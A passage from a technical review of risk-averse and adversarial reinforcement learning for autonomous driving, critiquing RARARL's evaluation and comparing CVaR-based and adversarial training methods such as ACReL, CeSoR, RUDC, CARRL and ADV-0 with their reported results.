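The 2019 table's title calls the scores "average best" catastrophe rewards, but the paper doesn't define the term. The phrase presumably refers to the best point on each curve, since the researchers tested the drivers repeatedly during training.

Choosing a driver's best checkpoint overstates its usual performance. Suppose a driver's true score stays at −1.0, and its measured score varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 0.3. The best of 20 independent checkpoints would then score about −0.44 on average. All six drivers were presumably scored this way, so the selection doesn't favour RARARL specifically, but it does favour drivers whose performance fluctuates. A score of −0.1 could come from a driver that is nearly always safe or from an erratic driver's best checkpoint.

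The best point may also differ between tests. If it does, each row's three scores belong to three versions of the same driver, and possibly no single version achieved all three. Anyone using the driver would have to pick one version without knowing the results of future tests.

The table has no error bars, and the paper doesn't mention repeated training runs with different random seeds. Adversarial training results can vary widely between runs. When Vinitsky and colleagues trained their hopping robot with one adversary, its reward in one test averaged 1,170 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 570, compared with an average of 410 for a robot trained without an adversary. The improvement is real, but a single run could have made it look twice as large or almost disappear.

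Results from newer methods also vary widely between runs. In a 2026 study by Wu and colleagues, the hopper trained with their method averaged 190 under attack and the one trained with RARL averaged 153, but the standard deviations over five runs were 191 and 112. Even with variation like this, the gap between −4.0 and −0.1 in the racing experiment is probably too large to be due to chance, and the orderly ranking supports this. The gap of 0.9 that the risk terms produced is less certain because it depends on only two drivers.

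### A familiar opponent on a familiar track

The attack test's results depend on the adversary used. The 2019 paper calls it "a trained adversarial agent" and the 2018 abstract calls it "our trained adversarial agent", but neither states which training run produced it. If it came from RARARL's own training, RARARL's driver was the only one of the six that had practised against it. Vinitsky's group found that agents tend to do well against the adversary they trained with, so part of the 0.9 could reflect familiarity.

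The scores are consistent with this suspicion. Every other driver did clearly worse against the adversary than against random actions, but RARARL's driver scored −0.1 in both tests. It may have become so robust that an adversary controlling one action in eleven cannot endanger it. Or the driver may still have a weakness that this adversary failed to find but a new one would.

Wu and colleagues use a stricter test that could distinguish between these explanations. After training, they freeze the protagonist and train a new adversary against it. The racing experiment has no such test. The closest substitute is its test with random actions, in which no driver faces an opponent it trained against, although two of the drivers had trained with the same kind of disturbance. In that test, the risk terms improved the adversarially trained driver's score from −0.5 to −0.1, a smaller gain than under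 attack but still large relative to the starting score.

Both disturbed tests also use the training schedule, so they don't show whether a driver can handle two bad actions in a row or a steering fault that lasts a second.

The most surprising omission is a test for overfitting to the simulator, since reducing it was one of the stated motives for the method. Pan and colleagues present the plain DQN as an example of a driver that may fail elsewhere, but they ran all their tests on the training track with the same car. They varied who chose some of the actions, but not the tyre grip, the car's weight, the camera or the shape of the road. An oval is also a particularly narrow test, because it has only a few long bends to learn.

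The original RARL experiments had already varied mass and friction, and tests with altered physics are now routine. Wu and colleagues test each protagonist without an adversary over a range of masses, frictions and similar properties every five rounds of training. A RARARL driver might do well in such a test, but the racing results provide no evidence either way.

### Replications and later comparisons

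The closest thing to a repetition of the experiment is the 2018 abstract by Pan and colleagues, the same group. It describes the same six drivers and three tests, and reaches the same conclusion with a risk constant of 1 for the adversary instead of 0.1. If the researchers retrained all the drivers for the 2019 paper, this suggests that the result doesn't depend on the exact constant. Neither version states whether they did, and the abstract reports its results only as curves.

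RARARL appears to have no independent replication or public code. The group's project page presents the three sets of test curves. RARL, by contrast, has an unofficial implementation on GitHub, Jekyll1021's *Tensorflow implementation for Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. Anyone reproducing RARARL would have to guess at the unclear points in its printed formulas and masks, and different guesses could lead to different results.

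Later researchers cite the method more often than they run it. Wu and colleagues described it in 2025 as a way to reduce catastrophic failures, and in 2026 explained in some detail how their treatment of risk differs from it. In both studies, they compared their methods with ordinary training, RARL and three of its successors, but not with RARARL. The 2026 method suppresses the disagreement that RARARL uses as its signal, so a direct comparison would have shown which approach works better on the same task.

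Driving research shows the same gap. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* compares its method with three standard algorithms, two that add safety measures and one that trains against attacks. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* compares its method with the same algorithms. Under the strongest attack it tested, its method succeeded on 61.33% of trips, compared with 38.67% for the best of the others. Neither paper tests RARARL, so how it would compare with these methods is unknown.

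The broadest recent comparison also omits RARARL, though it includes RARL. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 17 algorithms in one software library and tested them under 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance. The robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but both did markedly worse as the disturbances grew. The kind of disturbance a method was designed for didn't reliably predict which disturbances it would handle well. RARARL's good results with disturbed actions are therefore a weak basis for expecting good results with, say, changed friction or a faulty camera.

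The most direct descendant of RARARL is a method for trading shares. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Agents for Trading Markets*, Gao, Lui and Hernandez-Leal (2021) note that RARARL had performed well in experiments but was not guaranteed to converge. They adapted it to a simulated market that replays real data for a single stock. Every second, the trading agent buys, sells or does nothing. Its only inputs are its current holdings and the balance between buy and sell orders, so a table can store its value estimates without a neural network.

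Their basic risk-averse trader has several such tables. Like RARARL's driver, it follows one randomly chosen table and subtracts a multiple of the variance between the tables. The pseudocode subtracts this penalty from the chosen table's own estimate, not from the mean; the 2019 paper doesn't specify which it uses. The trader also gives unexpected losses more weight than unexpected gains when it updates its tables. This makes the learned values themselves cautious, so the caution persists after training, whereas RARARL's driver drops its penalty at test time.

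Gao and colleagues prove that this trader's values converge to the best ones for a risk-averse objective. The proof doesn't extend to their practical version with a learning adversary. They have a guarantee for another adversarial version, but it requires the program to compute an equilibrium between the two players at every step, and the guarantee relies on assumptions that may not hold in a real market.

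They compared the practical version with the basic trader using the Sharpe ratio, which is the average profit relative to its volatility. In a market with a trained adversary, the ratio was 0.93 for the trader that had practised with an adversary and 0.53 for the one that had not. In a market with additional traders who act at random, the ratios were 1.07 and 0.95. Both results come from 80 experiments and favour adversarial training. However, both traders were risk-averse, so the comparison can't confirm that risk terms and a learned adversary work best together. The adversary in the test was also the one the winning trader had trained against, and that trader's advantage was more than three times as large against it as against the random traders.

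## Risk aversion based on the distribution of outcomes

RARARL penalises an action when its ten estimates of the action's value disagree, but this disagreement fades with training, even if the action stays dangerous. The main alternative is to learn the whole distribution of an action's returns and choose actions by the worst part of that distribution. Hoel and colleagues' truck avoided nearly all its collisions this way. The usual measure of the worst part is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average return over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes.

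### The average of the worst outcomes

If α is the chosen fraction, the definition is

CVaR(Z) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, for u from 0 to α

Here Z is the return, and F⁻¹(u) is the level that the return stays at or below with probability u. Integrating over the worst fraction α of returns and dividing by α gives their average. CVaR equals the expected return at α = 100% and approaches the worst possible return as α approaches zero.

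The action from the earlier example returns 20 if all goes well and −2 after a crash, with a known crash probability of 5%. Its expected return is 18.9. The worst tenth of its outcomes is half crashes and half good trips, so its CVaR at α = 10% is (−2 + 20) / 2 = 9. A safe action that always returns 18.5 has a CVaR of 18.5 at every level. A driver that maximises CVaR therefore chooses the safe action at any α below about 73%, and more data would not change this choice because the crash probability is already known.

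The best policy can depend on the choice of α. The table shows the CVaR of the three policies from the start of the report. The fast policy crashes once in 1,000 trips, the moderate one once in 100,000, and the careful one never.

| Policy | α = 100% (average) | α = 10% | α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8.99 | −0.1 | −91 |
| Moderate | 8.79 | 8.70 | 7.79 |
| Careful | 8.50 | 8.50 | 8.50 |

Each policy scores best in one column. The moderate policy scores best at 10% because only one in 10,000 of the trips in its worst tenth ends in a crash. A small α therefore makes a driver more cautious but doesn't set a limit on the crash rate.

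### Ignoring good surprises

Suppose a driver earns 10 on every trip, and a change to its policy lets it earn 40 on half of its trips and 10 on the rest. The average rises from 10 to 25, but the variance rises from 0 to 225. With a penalty of 0.1 times the variance, the driver's score falls from 10 to 2.5, so it would reject the change even though no trip gets worse. Its CVaR stays at 10 for any α up to 50% and increases for larger α, to 15 at α = 60%, for example.

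*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) explains the difference with four conditions that a *coherent* measure of risk must meet. CVaR meets all four, while the average minus a variance penalty meets only one. One condition is that a strategy with better results in every case must not count as riskier. Another is that multiplying every reward by ten must multiply the measure by ten. CVaR therefore ranks actions the same way whatever the units of reward, which avoids the scaling problem of RARARL's constant λ.

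CVaR can also ignore too much of the distribution. At α = 10%, the driver in the example is indifferent between earning 10 every time and sometimes earning 40. Rigter showed that several policies can share the best possible CVaR, and developed an algorithm that picks the one with the highest average outcome.

### An adversary with a budget

CVaR has an exact connection to adversarial training. It equals the lowest expected return that an adversary can cause by changing the probabilities of the outcomes, provided it makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely:

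CVaR(Z) = min E[ξZ], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

The multiplier ξ can differ between outcomes, and the condition E[ξ] = 1 keeps the total probability at 100%. At α = 10%, the adversary can multiply the 5% crash probability by ten, to 50%. The expected return is then 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 20 = 9, the same figure as before. At α = 5%, the adversary can make the crash certain, so the CVaR is −2.

In 2015, Yinlam Chow and three co-authors extended this result to sequences of decisions. Their adversary multiplies the probabilities of what happens after each action, and the product of these multipliers over the whole trip must not exceed 1/α. The policy's expected return against the strongest such adversary equals its CVaR with no adversary.

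Suppose a crash requires two mishaps in a row, each with a probability of 10%, so that it naturally happens on 1% of trips. With a budget of 10, the adversary can raise this to 10%, either by making the first mishap certain and leaving the second alone or by multiplying both probabilities by about 3.2. If it got a new budget of 10 at every step, it could make the crash certain.

The same distinction applies to CVaR, which can be calculated over whole trips or reapplied at each step. Rigter illustrates this with two successive random events, each with two equally likely results. The worst two of the four possible trips lose 2 and 4 points, an average of 3. Taking the worst half at each step leaves only the worst trip, which loses 4. Over ten such steps, the stepwise method would consider only one trip in 1,024, which can make a driver far too cautious.

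RARARL's adversary controls one step in eleven for as long as the trip lasts, so no fixed budget limits it over the whole trip. It can also choose actions that would never occur naturally, whereas the CVaR adversary can only make possible events more or less likely. The strength of RARARL's adversary therefore doesn't correspond to any particular α.

### Training against the budgeted adversary

*ACREL* (Godbout, Raparthy et al., 2021) turns this result into a game between two learning players. At each step, the agent picks an action. The adversary receives its remaining budget and the probabilities of all possible next states, and sets a multiplier for each state. The simulator draws the next state from the altered probabilities and divides the budget by that state's multiplier. As in RARARL, the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's.

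For example, a car might have a one-in-three chance of skidding. An adversary with a budget of 10 doubles that to two in three, which halves the chance that the car stays on course. If the car skids, the budget falls to 5. If it stays on course, the budget rises to 20, and the adversary can do more damage later.

Both players maximise their own expected return, so neither needs a special measure of risk. Godbout and colleagues proved that at the equilibrium of the game, the agent has the best possible CVaR for α = 1 / budget. A designer who cares about the worst 4% of trips would therefore give the adversary a budget of 25. Earlier adversarial methods have no such rule. Godbout and colleagues point out that RARL's link to CVaR is only informal, and that a limit on each single step, as in Tessler and colleagues' approach, is hard to set. If the limit is too loose, the worst disturbance can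 occur at every step and the agent becomes overcautious.

The paper tests its method, ACReL, only in a small grid world, where an agent walks to a goal past a pool of lava. The agent loses 0.035 points for each step, gains 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for entering the lava. One action in ten is random, so the shortest path, right beside the lava, is risky. As the budget rose from 1 to 25 to 100, the agents learned to keep further from the lava. They did about as well as agents trained with an existing method that learns the distribution of returns, although some training runs of both methods ended with poor policies.

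The adversary learned to manage its budget. It was most active at the start, where the agent was close to the lava. When the agent was far from both the lava and the goal, the adversary kept the chance of a random action below one in ten, saving its budget for the dangerous stretch near the goal.

ACReL would be hard to apply to RARARL's car. The adversary needs a list of possible next states with their probabilities, which a grid world can provide but a racing simulator with camera images can't. Godbout and colleagues note that other kinds of disturbance might still work in practice, though the guarantee would no longer hold. Their proof that training reaches the equilibrium also assumes smooth and convex rewards and transitions, but a reward that drops suddenly at a crash isn't smooth.

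### An error in the step-by-step calculation

Chow's group also proposed an algorithm for finding the policy with the best CVaR. It tracks the remaining budget, works backwards from the end of the trip, and picks the best action for every combination of state and budget. Many researchers built on it, including some who planned the motion of automated vehicles. Hau, Delage and colleagues then proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that the algorithm can choose the wrong policy.

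Their counterexample uses abstract states, but it can be restated as a driving problem. A driver reaches a gap in traffic on half of its trips. Waiting returns 0, while taking the gap returns 100 with 60% probability and −50 otherwise. The other half always return 10, and α is 50%. If the driver always waits, the worst half of its trips return 0. If it always takes the gap, the worst half consists of the 20% of trips that return −50 and another 30% that return 10, for an average of −14. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0.

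The algorithm wrongly computes a value of 4 because it lets the driver choose an action after the adversary has used part of its budget. If the adversary sent the driver to the gap on every trip, it would use its whole budget of 2, and the driver could then take the gap without further interference and earn 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40 on average. In the algorithm's calculation, the adversary therefore does best by sending the driver to the gap on only 60% of trips, which gives an overall value of 4 whichever action the driver chooses. A real driver can't adjust to the adversary's remaining budget, because its policy is fixed and the CVaR depends on whichever trips turn out worst under that policy.

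Dividing the budget into finer levels doesn't remove the error. But the calculation is correct for a fixed policy, so it can still measure how risky a given driver is. Hau and colleagues add that algorithms that track the reward earned so far, instead of the budget, don't have this problem.

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) explains when the error occurs. If a policy changes its action according to the remaining budget, it may be impossible to build the worst reweighting of whole trips from single steps without also changing the policy's actions. The calculation then misses this worst case, so its errors always make a policy look safer than it is. In a second example, the best policies for α = 25%, 50% and 75% require three different actions in the same state with the same remaining risk level. No single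 policy of this type can be best for every α, so Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate one for each level of risk.

ACReL's main result still holds because it relies on the CVaR of a given policy, for which the calculation is correct. Its experiment is less reliable because the agents were compared with "true optimal" paths computed with a method from the 2015 paper, and those paths may not have been optimal.

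### Safe left turns and abandoned merges

*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019) applied CVaR to driving in the same year as the full RARARL paper. One neural network estimates the mean and variance of the future return, and a second learns the actions with the highest CVaR. Both receive α as an input, and the algorithm draws a new α for each training trip, so a user can later make the driver more or less cautious without retraining it.

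The driver controls only the car's acceleration. In one task the car turns left across oncoming traffic, and in the other it merges onto a highway. Other cars may yield, ignore the driver or speed up when it comes near, and the driver can't tell in advance which they will do. The driver loses 50 points for a collision, earns more for a completed manoeuvre the sooner it ends, and earns nothing for an unfinished one.

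The researchers then ran 100 trials in each of six new traffic conditions, in which the other cars were up to 15 metres per second faster, more numerous, or both. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the six conditions. DDPG, like PPO, is a standard algorithm that maximises the average return.

| Driver | Left turn: collisions | Merge: collisions | Merge: completed |
|---|---|---|---|
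| CVaR, α = 2% | 0% | 0–1% | 1–7% |
| CVaR, α = 30% | 0% | 0–1% | 43–57% |
| CVaR, α = 60% | 0–3% | 0–2% | 70–94% |
| CVaR, α = 100% | 15–26% | 8–18% | 76–92% |
| DDPG | 6–20% | 1–5% | 95–99% |
| PPO | 15–49% | 24–40% | 59–76% |

At α = 30% or less, the driver completed every left turn without a collision in traffic it had never seen, although 100 trials can't rule out a true collision rate of up to about 3%. The merge results are much worse. The most cautious driver had almost no collisions, but it hardly ever merged. It had completed all 100 trials in the traffic it trained on, so the change in traffic was enough to stop it from merging. DDPG completed nearly every merge with only a few collisions, and many users would prefer it for merging.

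The α = 100% driver should perform about as well as DDPG, since both are meant to maximise the average return. But even in the original traffic, it collided on 15% of left turns and 8% of merges, while DDPG had no collisions in either. This may be because one network can't handle every level of caution equally well. Comparing the cautious settings with this weaker driver exaggerates the benefit of CVaR, so DDPG is the fairer baseline.

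Tang and colleagues had first tried to make the driver safer by raising the collision penalty to 1,000 points, but the resulting policies were overly conservative and often didn't attempt the manoeuvre. A rough calculation shows why both a higher penalty and CVaR can have this effect. A merge that takes 50 steps earns about 33 points, and waiting earns 0. With the original penalty of 50, a driver that maximises the average merges as long as the risk of a collision is below 39%. With a penalty of 1,000, the limit drops to about 3%. With the original penalty and CVaR at α = 2%, it is 0.8%. If faster traffic raises the estimated risk above the limit, the driver prefers to wait.

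CVaR thus does not itself prevent excessive caution, but α is easier to adjust than a penalty. The researchers also tested their trained drivers in CARLA without further training. At α = 20%, the driver completed all 100 left turns and 83% of merges, and collided in 2% of merges. At α = 100%, the driver collided in 42% of left turns and 24% of merges.

### A misprinted formula and a bell curve

Tang's group assumes that returns follow a normal distribution, so that a simple formula gives the CVaR. The paper prints this formula as

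CVaR = mean − (φ(α) / Φ(α)) × standard deviation

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point. The definition of CVaR leads to a different factor, φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α. The table compares the two.

| α | Printed factor | Correct factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.79 | 2.42 |
| 10% | 0.74 | 1.75 |
| 100% | 0.29 | 0 |

The printed factor would be right if α stood for a number of standard deviations instead of a probability. With α as a probability, the factor barely changes between 2% and 10%, and it makes the driver slightly cautious even at 100%. A program that used the printed factor with α = 2% would maximise the average of the worst 51% of outcomes. It is unclear from the paper whether the experiments used the printed formula or the correct one, so the α values in the results may not mean what they appear to.

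Even with the correct factor, the bell-curve formula depends only on the mean and the standard deviation, so it again penalizes unusually good outcomes. The driver that earns 10 on half its trips and 40 on the rest has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 15. At α = 10%, the formula gives 25 − 1.75 × 15, or about −1, although the driver never earns less than 10.

A bell curve can also understate the risk of a rare crash. If a manoeuvre returns 30 on 99% of attempts and −50 on the rest, its CVaR at α = 1% is −50, but a bell curve with the same mean and variance gives about 8. Tang and colleagues defend the bell curve by arguing that the collision penalty limits how bad a return can be. They suggest mixtures of distributions or distributions with heavier tails for future work.

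The paper's proof also gives little support for using the method in unpredictable traffic, because it assumes that the policy is deterministic and that each action always leads to the same next state. Under those conditions nothing is random, so the CVaR equals the average. The case for the method in such traffic therefore depends on the experiments.

### Learning from the worst few episodes

Some methods train directly on the worst episodes without estimating the distribution of outcomes. They run a batch of episodes, keep the fraction α with the lowest returns, and adjust the policy to improve them. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) explain that this is slow because the algorithm throws away 95% to 99% of its experience when α is between 1% and 5%, which they describe as typical.

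The discarded episodes include the most successful ones. The researchers call this *blindness to success* and demonstrate it in a maze like McCarthy and colleagues', where the long path again avoids the guard. The guard is present in 20% of episodes and demands 32 points on average, so the long path has the best CVaR. When an untrained agent happens to reach the goal by the long path, the episode is too good to be among the worst 5%, so the algorithm never learns from it.

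Learning can stop completely when many episodes share the same lowest return. The algorithm weights each of the worst episodes by how far its return lies below the cut-off for the worst fraction α. If the cut-off equals the lowest return, every weight is zero. In the maze, up to 90% of a standard method's episodes reached neither the guard nor the goal, all with the same low return.

Greenberg and colleagues proved how unlikely the algorithm is to escape. If a share β of episodes has the same lowest return, and β is larger than α, the probability of escaping within n updates is at most

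n × exp(−2N(β − α)²)

where N is the number of episodes in a batch. With α = 5%, β = 25% and N = 400, the chance of escaping within a million updates is less than one in ten million.

The remedy, CeSoR, has two parts. Training starts with α = 100%, so the agent can first learn from its successes, and α then falls gradually to its target. Meanwhile, a sampler learns which conditions lead to low returns and produces them more often, and the algorithm gives the resulting episodes less weight to compensate. If the sampler could draw episodes exactly from the worst fraction α, training would be as efficient as ordinary reinforcement learning.

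In the group's driving game, the agent follows another car, which makes an emergency stop with a probability of 0.2%. Ordinary sampling rarely produces such a stop, but CeSoR's sampler can make it common in training. In one test example, an agent trained for the best average outcome had an accident, one trained with a standard CVaR method stayed too far behind, and one trained with CeSoR kept a safe distance. In the maze, the driving game and a server-allocation task, CeSoR learned faster than the standard CVaR method and achieved a better CVaR and a better average.

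Like RARARL's adversary, the sampler makes dangerous situations more frequent. However, it corrects for the change in frequency, so the agent still learns the CVaR of the original traffic. The sampler can also only vary conditions that the designer has listed and can control, such as the probability of an emergency stop, while RARARL's adversary can learn for itself how to make the car hit the wall.

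### CVaR with a safety filter

Li and colleagues combine CVaR with an ensemble in a recent driving system called RUDC ("risk-sensitive and uncertainty-aware decision-making and control"). It drives through junctions without traffic lights, using five networks called *critics*. Each critic describes the distribution of returns by 32 values, ordered from worst to best. The driver maximises CVaR at α = 25%, which is the average of the lowest eight values, averaged again over the critics. This avoids the bell-curve problem because values at the top of the distribution have no effect.

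A *safety filter* checks each action before the car carries it out. It compares the car's distance from each nearby vehicle and road edge with a safety margin, and limits how quickly the car may approach that margin. If an action would break the limit, the filter replaces it with the most similar action that wouldn't.

The filter is stricter when the system's uncertainty is higher. The measure of uncertainty combines each critic's spread of bad outcomes with the disagreement between the critics' CVaR estimates. RUDC therefore uses disagreement while the car is driving, whereas RARARL's driver does not use it after training.

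The table shows the results for trips to random destinations, except for the last column, which shows violations in a denser left-turn task. A violation is a collision or a breach of traffic rules, and a trip counts as frozen if the car runs out of time. The plain baseline is SAC, a standard algorithm that maximises the average return.

| Driver | Violations | Frozen | Completed | Speed | Violations, dense left turn |
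|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 21.1% | 3.5% | 75.4% | 8.5 m/s | 35.3% |
| Baseline with an ensemble | 15.2% | 5.9% | 78.9% | 7.9 m/s | 28.5% |
| RUDC without the filter | 10.1% | 0.1% | 89.4% | 7.8 m/s | 15.5% |
| RUDC | 4.5% | 3.2% | 92.3% | 7.3 m/s | 7.9% |
| Filter with fixed strictness | 4.6% | 86.2% | 9.2% | 3.8 m/s | 3.4% |

The driver without the filter had less than half as many violations as the baseline and almost never froze, but it drove 0.7 metres per second slower. Adding the filter cut the remaining violations by more than half. But with fixed strictness, the filter brought the car to a standstill on most trips, so the strictness had to be adjusted to the uncertainty.

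These figures don't isolate the effect of CVaR, because RUDC without the filter also differs from the baseline in its ensemble and its use of distributions. A version of SAC that learned the distribution but maximised the average had 14.6% violations, so CVaR probably accounts for some of the further drop to 10.1%. When Li and colleagues varied α from 10% to 100%, lower values generally reduced violations, but at very low values the driver treated normal situations as dangerous and froze, as Tang's had done in the merge task. They chose 25% as the best compromise.

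Ensemble size mattered less. Going from three critics to five improved both safety and the completion rate, but using seven or ten brought no consistent gain and took longer to run. With five critics, the whole system took about 22 milliseconds per decision on average and never more than 60, fast enough for ten decisions per second.

RUDC has no adversary, so its driver meets dangerous situations only as often as the simulated traffic produces them. This was often enough here, since even the finished system had a violation on one trip in 22. A driver that crashed once in 10,000 trips would get much less guidance from CVaR at α = 25%, because crashes would make up one in 2,500 of its worst quarter of trips.

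## Adversaries that aim for crashes in simulated traffic

RARARL's adversary took over the steering on an empty track, so the worst it could do was drive into a wall. On a road, much of the danger comes from other vehicles. Recent adversaries therefore leave the controls to the driver. Some disturb the driver's sensor readings, so it acts on a slightly false picture of the traffic. Others control a nearby vehicle and make it cut in or turn across the driver's path.

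Designers also have to choose the adversary's reward. It can be the negative of the driver's whole reward, as in RARARL, or a reward for crashes only. Of two methods from early 2026, one uses each approach.

### Five interventions per trip

*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* presents CARRL (criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning), which trains a driver against an adversary in a *general-sum* game, where one player's gain need not equal the other's loss. The adversary receives 1 point for a collision or similar failure and nothing otherwise. The driver's reward is its speed as a fraction of the maximum, 15 metres per second, minus 1 point for a failure. The adversary therefore gains nothing by only slowing the car down, even though this lowers the driver's reward.

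The adversary disturbs the driver's readings of the traffic on at most five of a trip's 30 steps. At each step, it sees the true situation, the action the driver is about to take and the number of interventions left. It then decides whether to intervene and which acceleration to provoke. When it intervenes, the driver still chooses the action, but from disturbed readings.

The argument for the limit is that real dangers cluster in a few moments, and that a driver under constant attack hardly ever practises normal driving. But the limit also makes disturbed experience scarce, with only five disturbed steps to 25 normal ones per trip. CARRL therefore stores the two kinds of steps in separate replay buffers and takes half of every training batch from each, so it replays each disturbed step about five times as often as a normal one.

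RARARL keeps separate buffers for each player, so its driver never learns directly from the adversary's steps. CARRL's driver can learn from steps with disturbed readings because the driver itself chose the actions in them. A further constraint keeps the actions it chooses from disturbed readings close to those it would choose from true ones.

The test is a left turn across traffic in the simulator SUMO, where the driver controls only acceleration. The table shows the share of trips with a collision, and the average speed without disturbance.

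| Driver | Undisturbed | Mild | Medium | Strong | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0% | 82.17% | 87.33% | 90.00% | 12.97 m/s |
| SAC | 10.83% | 56.67% | 87.00% | 90.83% | 12.81 m/s |
| SAC with a safety constraint | 3.67% | 31.83% | 50.50% | 61.33% | 12.68 m/s |
| Trained under constant attack | 18.33% | 51.83% | 57.83% | 65.17% | 12.73 m/s |
| CARRL | 0% | 3.67% | 4.40% | 38.67% | 10.98 m/s |

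Under mild disturbance, CARRL crashed on 3.67% of trips, against 31.83% for the best of the other methods. The strong disturbance is only 40% larger than the medium one, but it raises CARRL's collision rate almost ninefold. The paper's headline claim is a reduction of at least 22.66% in every case. That figure is the gap in percentage points under strong disturbance, which is a relative reduction of 37%.

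CARRL's driver is also 15% slower than PPO on undisturbed trips, which may account for some of its safety. Speed is probably not the whole explanation, because under strong disturbance the constrained version of SAC slowed to 11.42 metres per second, close to CARRL's 11.28, and still crashed much more often. However, unlike the other drivers, CARRL's had trained against this kind of adversary.

The driver trained under constant attack crashed on 18.33% of undisturbed trips, while PPO had no crashes. The attacks may explain only part of this, because plain SAC crashed on 10.83% without training against an adversary. A cleaner comparison is with CARRL trained without its limit of five interventions. This driver was too aggressive and crashed more often than standard CARRL even on undisturbed trips, which the paper attributes to a shortage of normal experience.

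The researchers also tested both versions against an adversary that could intervene at every step. CARRL had 26.83% fewer collisions than the version trained without a limit, but completed 6.5% fewer trips. If both figures are percentage points, the share of trips that ended with neither a collision nor a completed turn must have been about 33 percentage points higher for CARRL. Its driver apparently avoided many crashes by waiting until time ran out.

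### Rewriting another vehicle's path

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* defends the zero-sum reward. In its method, ADV-0, the adversary controls a nearby vehicle, and its reward is the negative of the driver's whole return. The paper argues that an adversary rewarded only for collisions misses other failures, such as leaving the road or stalling at a junction, and that the driver then overfits to a few kinds of collision. The CARRL paper objects that a zero-sum adversary wastes its attacks on disturbances that aren't dangerous.

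Which objection matters more probably depends on the driver. Attacks that only delay a driver reveal little about safety if it already completes its trips, but if it often leaves the road, an adversary that ignores those departures misses a serious danger.

ADV-0 starts from traffic scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, recorded on real roads, and replays them in the simulator MetaDrive. A network trained on normal traffic proposes several future paths for one vehicle. For each path, the algorithm estimates the driver's return J by comparing the path with the driver's recent routes through the same scene. It then picks a path at random, with probabilities proportional to

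exp(−J/τ)

where the *temperature* τ sets how strongly the choice favours harmful paths. If two paths differ by 0.1 in estimated return, the more harmful one is 2.7 times as likely at τ = 0.1, but only 2% more likely at τ = 5. The researchers got the best results at 0.1. Much lower temperatures always selected the worst path and probably overwhelmed the driver early in training, while τ = 5 made the method little better than domain randomisation.

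ADV-0 also retrains the network, because choosing among proposed paths isn't enough if the network seldom proposes a dangerous one. A path with a natural probability of 1% is missing from a set of 32 proposals about 72% of the time. ADV-0 pairs up proposed paths, marks the path with the lower estimated return in each pair as preferred, and trains the network to make preferred paths more likely. A penalty keeps the network close to its original model of traffic. Because the estimates use the driver's recent routes, the preferences change as the driver improves.

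The estimates replace full simulations because simulating every proposal would take too long. In a test with full simulations, the driver's average return was 29.9 against paths chosen using the estimates, compared with 27.6 against the most harmful paths.

The table shows the share of test scenes in which the driver crashed, averaged over six learning algorithms with five training runs each. CAT is a method from 2023 that looks for paths likely to cause a collision with the driver. The last column includes two more kinds of attack.

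| Training traffic | Recorded traffic | CAT's attacks | ADV-0's attacks | All five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 20.9% | 36.8% | 37.4% | 32.0% |
| Heuristic attacks | 20.1% | 31.1% | 33.1% | 28.7% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 31.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| ADV-0 without retraining | 16.7% | 29.9% | 31.7% | 25.8% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 27.1% | 28.9% | 24.0% |

ADV-0's drivers handled even CAT's attacks better than drivers trained on those attacks, so they did not simply overfit to their own adversary. The comparison between CAT and ADV-0 without retraining is the closest test of the choice of reward. The zero-sum version did better by 2.1 percentage points on average, a modest gain since results typically varied by about 3 points between training runs.

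The heuristic attacks were the strongest, making a driver trained with PPO crash in 69.6% of scenes, compared with 40.7% for ADV-0's attacks. But training on the heuristic attacks produced worse drivers than training on ADV-0's.

A more demanding test used real dangerous moments from the recordings, such as those in which two vehicles came within 0.4 seconds of a collision. When the other vehicles could react, drivers trained with ADV-0 had near misses in about 63% of these scenes, compared with 83% for CAT and 90% for training on recorded traffic alone. This is better evidence of how the drivers would perform on real roads than success against generated attacks, although the tests were still simulated.

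The paper also derives a guarantee for real traffic, but it is too weak to be useful here. The guaranteed return is the return under attack minus

(√2 γV / (1 − γ)) × √D

where V is the highest possible value and D measures how far the adversary's traffic departs from the original model. With the common choice γ = 0.99, the factor before √D is about 140V. The guarantee then promises a positive return only if D is below about 0.00005, which means that the adversary has hardly changed the traffic at all.

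### Crashes that the driver could have avoided

An adversary that looks for collisions may find some that no driver could prevent, such as a car swerving into the driver's side from the next lane. If every action ends in the same crash, every action has the same low value, so the driver can't learn whether braking is better than swerving. The driver may then learn only to be cautious everywhere.

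Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, try to remove such scenes. Their method, AlignADV, tests each generated scene with a rule-based expert that knows exactly where every other vehicle will go. A scene counts as solvable if the expert completes at least 85% of the route without a collision. The network that proposes paths then learns from preferences, as in ADV-0, but the preferred path is the one that gives a solvable scene.

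After this retraining, the number of unsolvable scenes fell from 606 to 20 out of about 15,000. The shortest time to a collision stayed at about 0.58 seconds on average, so the remaining scenes were still dangerous. However, a scene that an expert with perfect foresight can solve may be impossible for a driver that has to guess what the other car will do.

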